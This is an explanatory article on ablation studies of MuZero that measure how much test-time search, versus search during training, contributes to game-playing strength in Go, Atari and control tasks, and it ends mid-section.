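# How much model-based game agents rely on planning at test time: the ablation studies

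## How a learned model is used in training and in play

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error and also has a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. A Go program, for example, can use a model to try out a line of play before placing a stone. Programs that look ahead have beaten human world champions at chess and Go, and in 2019 one such program, MuZero, set a record across 57 Atari video games. MuZero looks ahead throughout training as well as during play, so by the end of training its neural networks may already hold most of what one more search would find. Looking ahead during play may therefore explain less of its strength than it appears to.

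Ablation studies try to separate these two contributions. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect. Here that part is test-time planning (also called decision-time planning), in which the trained agent uses a model to look ahead before each action during evaluation.

### Agents, policies and models

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it observes the environment (a board or a screen, for example), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The reward might be points scored in a video game, or +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of a board game. The objective is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (0.997 for MuZero in Atari). A policy gives a probability to each possible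 action in a given state, and a value function estimates the return from that state. In the agents discussed here, neural networks compute both.

Model-free agents learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without predicting what the environment will do next. Other agents have a simulator that follows the game's actual rules. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used the built-in rules of Go, chess and shogi to search. When no simulator is available, an agent can use a learned model instead, which is a network that predicts the results of an action, such as the next internal state and the reward.

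*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) distinguishes methods that use a model to plan for the agent's current situation from methods that use it to improve the policy and value function. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls the first decision-time planning and the second background planning. MuZero uses the same search for both, which makes it a good subject for ablations but also means that we cannot tell from its final score alone which use of the search produced it.

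### MuZero's three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the model from three connected networks, which share one set of parameters θ:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns recent observations (the last 8 board positions in Go, the last 32 frames in Atari) into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, so applying it repeatedly simulates a sequence of moves. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$, which gives a probability for each action, and a value $v$. The raw policy is the policy that $f$ returns for $s^0$, without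 any search.

MuZero's hidden states only have to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. MuZero is not trained to reconstruct the board or the next video frame from them. The model does not contain the rules of the game either. MuZero rules out illegal moves at the current position, where it can query the real game, but deeper in the search it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur. The search can also continue past the end of an imagined game, in which case the network should keep predicting the same final value.

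### One simulation of the search

MuZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each node $s$ is a hidden state, and the edge for each action $a$ stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a running average return $Q(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s,a)$ that the prediction function gave to that action. When used this way, the raw policy is called the policy prior. Each simulation has three stages.

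In *selection*, the search starts at the current state and moves down the tree, using the formula below to choose an action at each node, until it chooses one it has never tried from that node.

In the *expansion* step, the dynamics function computes the reward and hidden state that this action leads to, the prediction function computes a policy and a value for the new state, and the search adds the state to the tree as a leaf. Each simulation calls each of the two networks at most once. It uses the leaf's value as an estimate of what would come after, instead of playing the game to the end.

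In the last step, *backup*, the search computes an estimate $G$ of the return for each edge on the path by adding the discounted predicted rewards to the discounted value of the leaf. It then replaces $Q$ with $(N \cdot Q + G)/(N+1)$, so that $Q$ remains the mean of all the edge's estimates, and increases $N$ by one.

The formula for selection, which goes by the name pUCT, picks the action with the largest value of

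$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C = c_1+\log\left(1+\frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of visits to all actions at $s$. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for actions that have a high prior probability and few visits; it grows slowly with $n$ and shrinks each time the action is visited. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. With $c_2$ this large, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 to $c_1$ even after 800 simulations. Since game scores can be of any size, MuZero also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far.

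The number of simulations before each action is the search budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. When the budget is spent, the visit counts at the root become the search's own policy:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$ the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts, and lower temperatures shift weight to the most visited action. The averages $Q$ affect the probabilities only through their influence on the visit counts.

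### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the raw policy wrongly favors the first, giving them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Every leaf below action one has value 0.45, every leaf below action two has value 0.9, and there are no intermediate rewards. The example uses $c_1 = 1.25$, omits the logarithm and the rescaling of $Q$, and gives unvisited actions $Q = 0$, as MuZero does. Before the first simulation, all visit counts are zero, so both actions score zero and the higher prior breaks the tie.

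| Simulation | Score of action one | Score of action two | Visit goes to | Counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.38 | one | 2 and 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | one | 5 and 0 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.84 | two | 5 and 1 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 1.36 | two | 5 and 2 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.13 | two | 5 and 5 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 1.08 | two | 5 and 7 |

Search doesn't visit action two, the better action, in the first five simulations. Its bonus climbs from 0.38 to 0.75, but action one has an observed value of 0.45 and action two has none yet. On the sixth simulation the bonus is large enough for search to choose action two, and that visit returns a value of 0.9. Search then keeps choosing action two. After twelve simulations the search policy is 0.42 for action one and 0.58 for action two, which reverses the raw policy's ranking. Action one gets its next visit on the seventeenth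 simulation, when the counts stand at 5 and 11.

With a budget of five simulations, the search would have returned action one, the prior's most probable action, with probability 1. Following that search would have been worse than sampling from the raw policy, which earns 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.585 on average, compared with 0.45 for the five-simulation search and 0.71 for the twelve-simulation search. With a budget of one, the only visit goes to the most probable action, so running one simulation is equivalent to not searching if the agent without search always plays its most probable action.

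Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give the general version. They show that the visit counts approximate the policy $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[P,\mathbf{y}], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}$$

where KL measures how far $\mathbf{y}$ departs from the prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. The weight $\lambda_N$ is the price of disagreeing with the prior. With two actions and $c = 1.25$ it is 0.40 at five simulations, 0.31 at twelve and 0.04 at 800. The counts are also a coarse approximation when there are few of them, and it can take many further simulations before a newly discovered good leaf shows up in them.

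### How search gets into the weights

MuZero learns from stored games. From a position in such a game it runs the encoder once, then feeds the moves that the agent actually played through the dynamics function for $K = 5$ imagined steps, and at each step compares its three predictions with three targets. Training minimises the loss

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \pi_{t+k})\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

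Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a prediction and its target.

The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's discounted estimate of the value after those ten steps. The last term discourages large weights.

The policy term, $\ell_{\text{policy}}$, is central to the ablations. It trains the raw policy to imitate the policy target $\pi$, the action probabilities computed by search. In the example above, training on the result of a twelve-simulation search would raise the prior on action two from 0.3 towards 0.58. The next search at that position starts from the improved prior and can improve on it again. Researchers call this loop approximate policy iteration, and it works only if the search result is better than the prior it started from.

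With a small budget that condition can fail. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose probabilities under the raw policy are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the raw policy yields 0.2 on average, but using two simulations to try the two most probable actions and then playing the better one yields 0. The same weakness appeared in training. MuZero failed to learn 9×9 Go when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, although every agent had 800 in evaluation, and it failed to learn the Atari game Ms. Pacman with four or fewer. A modified MuZero, which samples the actions to examine from the prior and chooses among them by a different rule, learned reliably in both games with two simulations per move. So when a small budget brings no benefit, the fault may lie in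 how the planner uses its simulations rather than in the model.

### Three jobs for one search

Search does three jobs in MuZero, and Hamrick and colleagues built their study on the fact that an experimenter can separate them.

The first use of search is to compute policy targets. The agent can run the search, store the visit counts for later training, and then sample its move from the raw policy instead of playing the move the search recommends. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also searches positions from old games again with the latest networks and trains on the new results. These searches only produce training targets, because the moves in those games have already been played.

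The second job of search is to choose actions while the agent collects training data. Stronger moves lead to positions that a weaker player seldom reaches, so search affects which positions the networks train on as well as the policy they learn to imitate. An experimenter can isolate this job by using a full search to pick the moves but computing the policy targets from a one-step lookahead.

The third use of search is to choose actions at test time. The weights no longer change at that point, so the search results are used only for the current move. MuZero normally uses search for all three purposes. Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of it that differ in which of these purposes they use search for.

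### Switching off, retraining, replacing

The ablation that requires the least compute turns off search in a trained agent. The weights stay the same, and the agent acts on its raw policy. The drop in score measures how much test-time planning adds to that agent, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to run search on every move.

The drop in performance when search is removed at test time does not measure how much search contributed to the agent's skill, because the raw policy was trained to imitate search results and may have absorbed them. In the two-action example, once search has moved the raw policy to 0.42 and 0.58, the most probable action is the right one, so a greedy player does equally well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played well in Atari with a single simulation, and they suggested that the raw policy had learned to "internalise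 the benefits of search". A small drop could therefore mean either that search never mattered or that it had already improved the policy during training.

The size of the drop also depends on how the agent turns probabilities into moves. With the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a budget of twelve, search raises the average result from 0.585 to 0.71 if the agent samples its moves, and from 0.45 to 0.9 if it always plays the most probable one. In published studies, Hamrick and colleagues sampled from the raw policy, whereas one test by Schrittwieser and colleagues used the policy's most probable move.

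To find out whether an agent needed search to become good, an experimenter has to train it again without search, or without one of the jobs search does in training. This takes far more computation, and the results are harder to interpret because removing search changes the targets, the positions the agent meets and, through both, every weight in the networks. Even the most reduced version of MuZero in the study by Hamrick and colleagues kept a one-step lookahead for its targets. Its model also learned to predict one step ahead, while the other versions learned to predict five, so the comparison with full MuZero mixes the effects of shallower search and a differently trained model. Hamrick and colleagues also compared agents after a fixed number of learning steps. An agent without search needs much less computation for those steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with the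 same total computation.

The third kind of ablation replaces a part. The experimenter keeps the trained networks and swaps the learned model for the simulator, swaps MCTS for another planner, or changes the search budget. If the score rises when the search runs on the true game, errors in the learned model were lowering it. If it does not rise, something else limits the score, such as the value function that rates the leaves. A swap can also change more than the intended part. A simulator may carry information that the agent could never have seen on the screen, such as when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will turn dangerous again. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, their version also ignored the policy prior, backed up the maximum value instead of the average, and chose the final move by value instead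 of visit count. The networks had not been trained with any of these changes, so a poor score could come from the mismatch as easily as from the planner.

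## MuZero's own tests in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues, who built MuZero, published the first ablations of it in their 2019 preprint and again in the journal version, in *Nature* in December 2020. Most of the tests kept a trained agent's weights fixed and changed only how much it searched before each move, while the rest changed the training itself. The team ran tests in Go and the full set of 57 Atari games, and looked most closely at one of those games, the maze game Ms. Pacman.

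### More thinking time in Go

For Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues varied a fully trained MuZero's search time from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move. In training, MuZero had run 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds, so the longest setting was 500 times the search time used in training. They measured playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% and a 400-point lead means 91%.

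*MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post about the paper, reports a total gain of more than 1,000 Elo in Go as thinking time increased from 0.1 to 50 seconds, similar to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. A player with a 1,000-point lead should win about 99.7% of games. The increase in time amounts to about nine doublings, so each doubling added roughly 110 points on average, enough to win about 65% of games against the same agent with half the time. Search at test time therefore added a great deal to what the agent had learned in training.

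The same test included AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules of Go and had also trained with 800 simulations per move. This comparison tested MuZero's learned model. Training had unrolled MuZero's dynamics function for only five steps, and a long search can go deeper and visit many more positions, which gives the model's errors more opportunity to distort the search. If those errors had done so, MuZero's strength would have levelled off while AlphaZero's kept rising. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at thinking times of up to 10 seconds, or about 80,000 simulations if the search runs at constant speed.

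AlphaZero and MuZero have separately trained networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model. AlphaZero's network has 20 residual blocks (a standard group of layers) and MuZero's has 16, and MuZero was already slightly stronger at the normal search budget. Better policy and value predictions could therefore have hidden a small loss from model errors, although a loss that grew steadily with search time would have been much harder to hide.

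### Search budgets across Atari

In Atari each game has its own trained agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all of them with 50 simulations per move and then evaluated them with budgets from 1 to 500. They measured the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}}-s_{\text{random}}}$$

which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human tester, and averaged it over the 57 games. With the usual 50 simulations the average is 4,999%.

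More search helped slightly up to about 100 simulations, after which the average score levelled off and then fell a little. The agents still performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the raw policy's most probable action. The plot's vertical axis runs from 3,500% to 5,500%, so the average without search was roughly 70% or more of the average with 50 simulations. Even 3,500% is far above human level, but search may still have added a fair amount.

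The Go and Atari tests cover different ranges of planning budget. The Go test runs from the budget used in training to 500 times that, while the Atari test runs from one fiftieth of the training budget to ten times it. Both tests cover the range from one to ten times the training budget, and their results differ there. Go strength was still climbing, while the Atari average stopped improving at about twice the training budget.

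An average over 57 games can also hide what happens in individual games. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' supplementary score table, about half of the average comes from seven games: Time Pilot, Assault, Krull, Chopper Command, James Bond, Frostbite and Phoenix. Some other games have no room for improvement. MuZero reached the maximum scores of 21 in Pong and 864 in Breakout in every one of 1,000 evaluation games. It scored 0 every time in Montezuma's Revenge, so we can't tell from the average whether search could help an agent that had learned to play that game.

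*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) later varied the number of simulations in individual games and found that the effect depended on the game. In Pong, the agent consistently achieved an optimal score regardless of the number of simulations, but in Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the number reached the thousands.

### The gap in Ms. Pacman

In a test reported in the supplement, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one Ms. Pacman agent with 50 simulations per move. At successive points in training, they evaluated it with several simulation budgets and also without search, when it played the most probable action of its raw policy. The agent played clearly and consistently better with search throughout training.

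Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a similar test in Go, with a network trained at 800 simulations. Longer searches helped much more than in Ms. Pacman and kept helping throughout training, in line with earlier results from AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. They took this as a sign that models are most useful in "precision planning domains", meaning games like Go in which a single move can decide the result.

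A lasting gap in Ms. Pacman is compatible with the small effect of search on the average across Atari. MuZero scored 243,401 in Ms. Pacman, or 3,659% on the human-normalised scale. As one of 57 games, Ms. Pacman contributes 64 points to the average of 4,999. If switching off search halved the agent's margin over random play there, the average would drop by 32 points, or less than 1%. Search could matter a lot in Ms. Pacman, and in a number of other games with moderate scores, without much effect on the average. But the small effect on the average does rule out a collapse in most of the high-scoring games.

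### Training with fewer simulations

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search MuZero needs during training by training separate Ms. Pacman agents with 5, 6, 7, 10, 25 and 50 simulations per move. They evaluated all of them with 50 simulations per move, so any difference in score comes from what the networks learned.

Ms. Pacman has eight possible actions, so a search with six simulations leaves at least two unvisited, and the policy target gives those a probability of zero even if they are good. Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised that the agent still learned an effective policy and improved rapidly. They suggested that MuZero can generalise between actions and situations, so that what it learns about an action in one position helps in others where the search never tried it. Agents trained with more simulations learned faster and reached much higher scores.

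*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* cites the same experiment as evidence that performance drops significantly when the simulation budget is low. One reason it gives is that training can only raise the probability of actions the search has tried at least once, and the selection rule may need a large budget to try some of them. Both readings fit the results, since six simulations are enough for the agent to start learning, but 50 produce a much better player.

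Each budget had one training run, so differences between budgets could be due to chance. This is a minor concern for Ms. Pacman. When Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated the standard training ten times, the final scores had a mean of 210,060 and a standard deviation of 15,521, or about 7%. Chance might explain a difference between the agents trained with six and seven simulations, but it is unlikely to explain a large jump. Single runs would have been nearly useless in Q\*bert, another Atari game, where the standard deviation was 193,266 around a mean of 237,394.

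Other games may not follow the same pattern. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero variants, found that the effect of the number of simulations in training differed between Atari games. In one game, an agent survived longer but never beat the boss, which lowered its average score. A variant trained with only two simulations, plus some added randomness in its choices, moved closer to the boss. Better lookahead may not raise the score if it makes the agent too cautious to reach the next source of points.

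### Replacing search with Q-learning

In the most drastic test, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed planning from both training and play. They kept the network size and amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the return of each action. They also replaced the network's separate policy and value outputs with a single output for these estimates. The training targets combined the rewards the agent received with the network's own estimate of later rewards.

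In Ms. Pacman, this agent reached the same final score as R2D2, the best model-free agent on the Atari benchmark before MuZero. The agent learned much more slowly than MuZero, and its final score was far lower. R2D2 scored 42,282 in the supplement's table, and MuZero's score of 243,401 is almost six times as high.

This difference can't be attributed to test-time planning, because the Q-learning agent also lacked search during training, the policy targets and the learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues conjectured that the difference came from training, where search gives the network a stronger learning signal than Q-learning, whose targets are noisy and inherit the errors of the network's own estimates. Comparing the Q-learning agent with MuZero's raw policy would isolate the effect of training, because neither uses search during play.

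### Two explanations for the small gain in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues offered two reasons why search adds so little to a trained Atari agent. One is that the raw policy has internalised the benefits of search. The other, which they suggested only tentatively, is that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. A better model might help a great deal at test time if the current one is limiting search, but it won't help if the policy has already absorbed what search can find.

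Let $S_{\text{raw}}$ be the score of the raw policy, $S_{\text{learned}}$ the score with search in the learned model, and $S_{\text{true}}$ the score that the same networks would get if the search ran in the real game. Then

$$S_{\text{learned}}-S_{\text{raw}} = (S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{raw}}) - (S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{learned}})$$

The left side is the gain the Atari test measured. On the right, the first bracket is the gain available from an accurate model, and the second is the loss from model errors. If internalisation explains the result, the first bracket is small. If model inaccuracy explains it, both brackets are large and mostly cancel.

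Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 4,500 without search and 5,000 when it searches with its learned model. If it would score 5,100 by searching with the real game's rules, search could add at most 600 points, and the learned model gained 500 of them. If it would score 8,000, search could add 3,500 points, and model errors lost 3,000 of them. The measured gain is 500 in both cases. In Go, AlphaZero supplied an approximate value for $S_{\text{true}}$, the score with the real rules, and the loss from model errors looked close to zero. The Atari tests had no such comparison, so they don't show whether search had little to add or model errors lost most of its benefit.

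The slight decline beyond 100 simulations suggests that something in the search is wrong, because performance would stay flat if the policy had already learned everything the search could teach it. The formula for $\lambda_N$ in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the policy prior a weight of 0.15 at 50 simulations and 0.06 at 500, with eight actions and $c = 1.25$. A long search therefore relies more on its own estimates of return, and any errors in them do more damage. These errors could come from the value function, the dynamics function or both.

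Ms. Pacman counts against the most extreme version of each explanation. Search improved play at every stage of training, and agents that trained with more search did better, so the model can't be so bad that searching in it is useless. The raw policy hadn't absorbed everything either, because search still improved play at the end of training. Partial absorption fits this lasting gap well. As the networks improve, search improves too, which raises the target the raw policy is trained to match. The raw policy can therefore absorb a great deal from search and still play worse than search does throughout training.

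A raw policy that plays well is also only indirect evidence of internalisation, because the game may need little lookahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues used only 50 simulations in Atari partly because good policies there are simpler than in board games. Their training-budget experiment shows that search during training made a large difference in Ms. Pacman, but every agent used 50 simulations at evaluation, so the scores don't show how good the raw policies were. Testing for internalisation requires agents that search during training and play without search, while testing for the effect of model errors requires trained Atari agents that search in the real game rather than in the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues ran both experiments.

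## Separating the three uses of search in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues presented their study at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. They expected search to help mainly by producing better policy targets, because comparing the outcomes of several actions gives the network a fairly precise signal about which action to credit. To test this, they removed one use of search at a time and trained the resulting agents on eight tasks.

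### Five variants, eight tasks

The variants differ in how they compute policy targets and in how they choose actions.

| Variant | Search behind the policy targets | Actions during training | Actions in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step | raw policy | raw policy |
| Learn | full | raw policy | raw policy |
| Data | one step | full search | raw policy |
| Learn+Data | full | full search | raw policy |
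| Learn+Data+Eval (standard MuZero) | full | full search | full search |

A full search has no depth limit. A one-step search tries actions only from the current state and rates each by its predicted reward and the value of the state it leads to. A model-free agent could do much the same by learning the value of each action directly, so Hamrick and colleagues treat One-Step as a baseline with as little planning as MuZero allows.

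Learn+Data and standard MuZero train in the same way, so the difference between their scores is the effect of switching off search in a trained agent. Every other comparison in the table also involves a difference in training.

Search has three jobs, each of which can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The study covers five of them. The other three use search in evaluation but not in both training jobs, so the study tests the effect of test-time search only on a policy that was trained with search in both. It therefore doesn't show what test-time search would add to a policy that had never learned from search.

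Three of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics simulations in which the agent moves a body by applying forces at its joints. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up and balance a two-part pendulum, and rewards are sparse. In Cheetah, it makes a two-dimensional animal run, and in Humanoid, it makes a human figure stand up. MCTS needs a finite list of actions, so Hamrick and colleagues divided each force into five levels.

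Two more tasks are the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero. In Hero, the player clears a path through a mine to rescue trapped miners. Minipacman is a small maze game with a new maze in every episode and ghosts that move partly at random. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The last task is 9×9 Go against Pachi, an open-source program that plays at the level of a strong amateur with the settings in this study.

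The search budget was 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other five tasks. Hamrick and colleagues ran each variant ten times on each task with different random seeds. They averaged the scores over the last 10% of training, took the median of the ten runs and converted it to a normalised score:

$$100\times\frac{s-s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

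A score of 0 is the level of an agent with random network weights, and 100 is the level of standard MuZero.

### The scores

Across the eight tasks, the median was 46.7 for One-Step, 68.5 for Learn, 66.7 for Data and 90.3 for Learn+Data, compared with 100 for standard MuZero. Search during training thus accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between One-Step and standard MuZero, or about 82%.

Learn beats One-Step by 21.8 points, and Data beats it by 20.0. If these gains were additive, Learn+Data would score 88.5, which is close to the actual 90.3. Consistent with this, a statistical test on all 400 training runs found clear effects for each of the three jobs and no sign that search-based targets help more or less when search also chooses the training moves.

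That is true on average but not for every task. Hamrick and colleagues tabulated per-task scores for three of the variants but gave the One-Step scores only as a graph. The tasks below are ordered by Learn+Data score, highest first.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
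| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

In Acrobot, the Learn variant was no better than an untrained agent. An agent that follows its raw policy from the start may almost never reach the upright position, and its searches then have no reward to learn from. Choosing the training moves by search let the Data variant start learning. In Sokoban, Learn reached 69.4, while Data solved nothing even though it used full search to choose its training moves. One-step targets apparently weren't good enough for its raw policy to learn from.

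Search helps the agent find useful experience about as much as it helps the agent learn from that experience, so the expectation that policy targets would matter most was only partly right. Learn did better than Data in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, but Data did better in the other five tasks, and the medians are almost equal.

The Data variant scored above standard MuZero in Hero and Minipacman. The Hero result could easily be chance, since the ten standard MuZero runs ranged from 16,105 to 37,181 points. In Minipacman, Data's normalised score of 104.9 corresponds to about 325 points, which is higher than the best of the ten standard runs (319). Full search seems to produce worse policy targets than one-step search in that game.

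### Behind the median of 90.3

Without test-time search, the trained agents' median score across the eight tasks is 90.3, a loss of about a tenth, but the loss varies widely by task. Agents scored 32.6 on Acrobot and 55.5 on Go, but 100.3 on Hero, where test-time search contributed nothing. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores, Sokoban and Ms. Pacman, so it would still be 90.3 if the Acrobot and Go scores were both zero. The mean, which does reflect how low those two scores are, is 81.0.

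The original units show more clearly what each agent lost. The table shows the median of the ten runs, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

| Task | With test-time search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 620 (591–633) | 203 (139–291) |
| Cheetah | 886 (868–905) | 840 (592–897) |
| Humanoid | 788 (712–863) | 692 (426–800) |
| Hero | 29,917 (16,105–37,181) | 29,970 (14,059–37,245) |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 (41,840–50,584) | 41,960 (33,780–49,256) |
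| Minipacman | 310 (304–319) | 300 (298–302) |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% (96–98%) | 85% (77–88%) |
| 9×9 Go, games won | 72% (70–77%) | 40% (34–44%) |

Without test-time search, the share of Sokoban puzzles the agent fails to solve rises from 3% to 15%. This fivefold increase looks modest in the normalised score, which is 88.1, because standard MuZero's success rate is already close to the maximum of 100%, where a small change in the success rate is a large change in the failure rate.

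For Go, the win rates can be converted to Elo. A player who wins a fraction $p$ of games has a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points over the opponent. Winning 72% of games puts the agent 164 points above Pachi, and winning 40% puts it 70 points below, so test-time search is worth about 235 points. If ratings against Pachi carry over to other opponents, the agent with search would win about 79% of its games against the same agent without it. Few Go players would describe that as retaining 55.5% of their strength, and the figure of 55.5 has no meaning outside this particular comparison with Pachi. Against a much weaker opponent, both agents would win nearly every game and the normalised score would be close to 100.

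The losses were consistent across runs in Acrobot, Sokoban, Go and Minipacman, where the worst run with test-time search beat the best run without it, even though the loss in Minipacman was only about 3%. In Cheetah the medians are close, but the worst run scored 868 with search and 592 without. In Humanoid the worst run scored 712 with search and 426 without. Test-time search appears to protect against a bad run in these two tasks, which matters to someone who has a single trained agent and can't count on it being the median one.

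Part of the gap could come from how the agents sample their moves rather than from a lack of lookahead. Agents without test-time search sample from the raw policy, whereas standard MuZero samples from the search policy, with a temperature that starts at 1 and falls by 5% every 5,000 learning steps. By the end of training, the temperature is about 0.2 in the Atari games and practically zero in the control tasks, where the agent plays the action its search visited most. The policy targets sharpen in the same way, so the raw policy should also concentrate on fewer actions. But networks don't match their targets exactly, and any probability left on a bad action lowers the raw policy's performance.

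In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised an imitation agent's win rate against the game's "very hard" built-in opponent from 84% to 88%, and a stronger agent's from 93% to 98%, without any search. The scores from Hamrick and colleagues don't show how much of the loss would disappear if the agent always played its most probable action. Doing so seems very unlikely to close the gap in Acrobot or Go, but it might close much of the gap in tasks where the agent lost only a few percent.

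### How deep the search in training has to be

Search during training accounts for most of the improvement over One-Step, so Hamrick and colleagues next asked how elaborate that search has to be. They trained agents that used search both to produce policy targets and to choose training moves, then evaluated the raw policy. Scores are relative to the Learn+Data agent, so a score of 100% in Go means winning 40% of games against Pachi.

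The first tests limited the depth of the search tree to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. When a simulation reaches the depth limit, it stops and backs up the value function's estimate for that state. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents that searched only two steps ahead learned reasonably good policies.

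In Go, two steps are a move and the opponent's reply. An empty 9×9 board has about 6,600 such pairs, and a search with 150 simulations can examine only about 2% of them. Such a search relies on the raw policy to select the right pairs and on the value function to evaluate the resulting positions. Both improve during training, so information about events much further ahead can reach the policy through many rounds of shallow search. The value function learns from games the agent played, which run beyond two moves.

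Depth still mattered in some environments. Hamrick and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between depth and score, which is +1 if every increase in depth raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it. It was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. Cheetah, Humanoid and Hero showed no reliable effect. A rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not its size, so the agent could still do well in Go at depth two despite the correlation of 0.96.

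In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search made the learned policy worse. This fits the high score of the Data variant, which used full search to choose moves but only one-step search for its targets. One possible cause is that MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action, while the ghosts in Minipacman move partly at random. Its predictions of the ghosts' positions therefore become less accurate as the search goes deeper.

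A second set of tests left the depth of the search tree unlimited but simplified how the search chose actions inside it. The search used the usual pUCT formula down to a chosen depth and sampled actions from the raw policy below it. When that depth was one, the search explored alternatives only for the next move and then followed the raw policy.

This simplification had no detectable effect in seven of the eight tasks. In the eighth, Go, exploration depth and score had a correlation of 0.52, but with only five runs per setting the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Hamrick and colleagues cite an earlier study that found deeper exploration important in Hex, another board game. In both games, a line of play that looks good may have only one refutation, which sampling from the raw policy can miss.

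The simpler search is faster because, when the agent explores only at the root, the simulations don't depend on each other's results and can run in parallel without a tree. One-step search is simpler still, and an agent could replace it with model-free methods. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that in some domains strong final performance may not require a model.

### How many simulations the training needs

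The number of simulations mattered more than their depth. Hamrick and colleagues varied the simulation budget during training, mostly with exploration at the root only, and found a strong positive effect overall. The rank correlation between budget and score was between 0.61 and 0.88 in every task except Go, where agents with small budgets didn't learn at all. In many tasks, however, the score fell again when the budget became too large.

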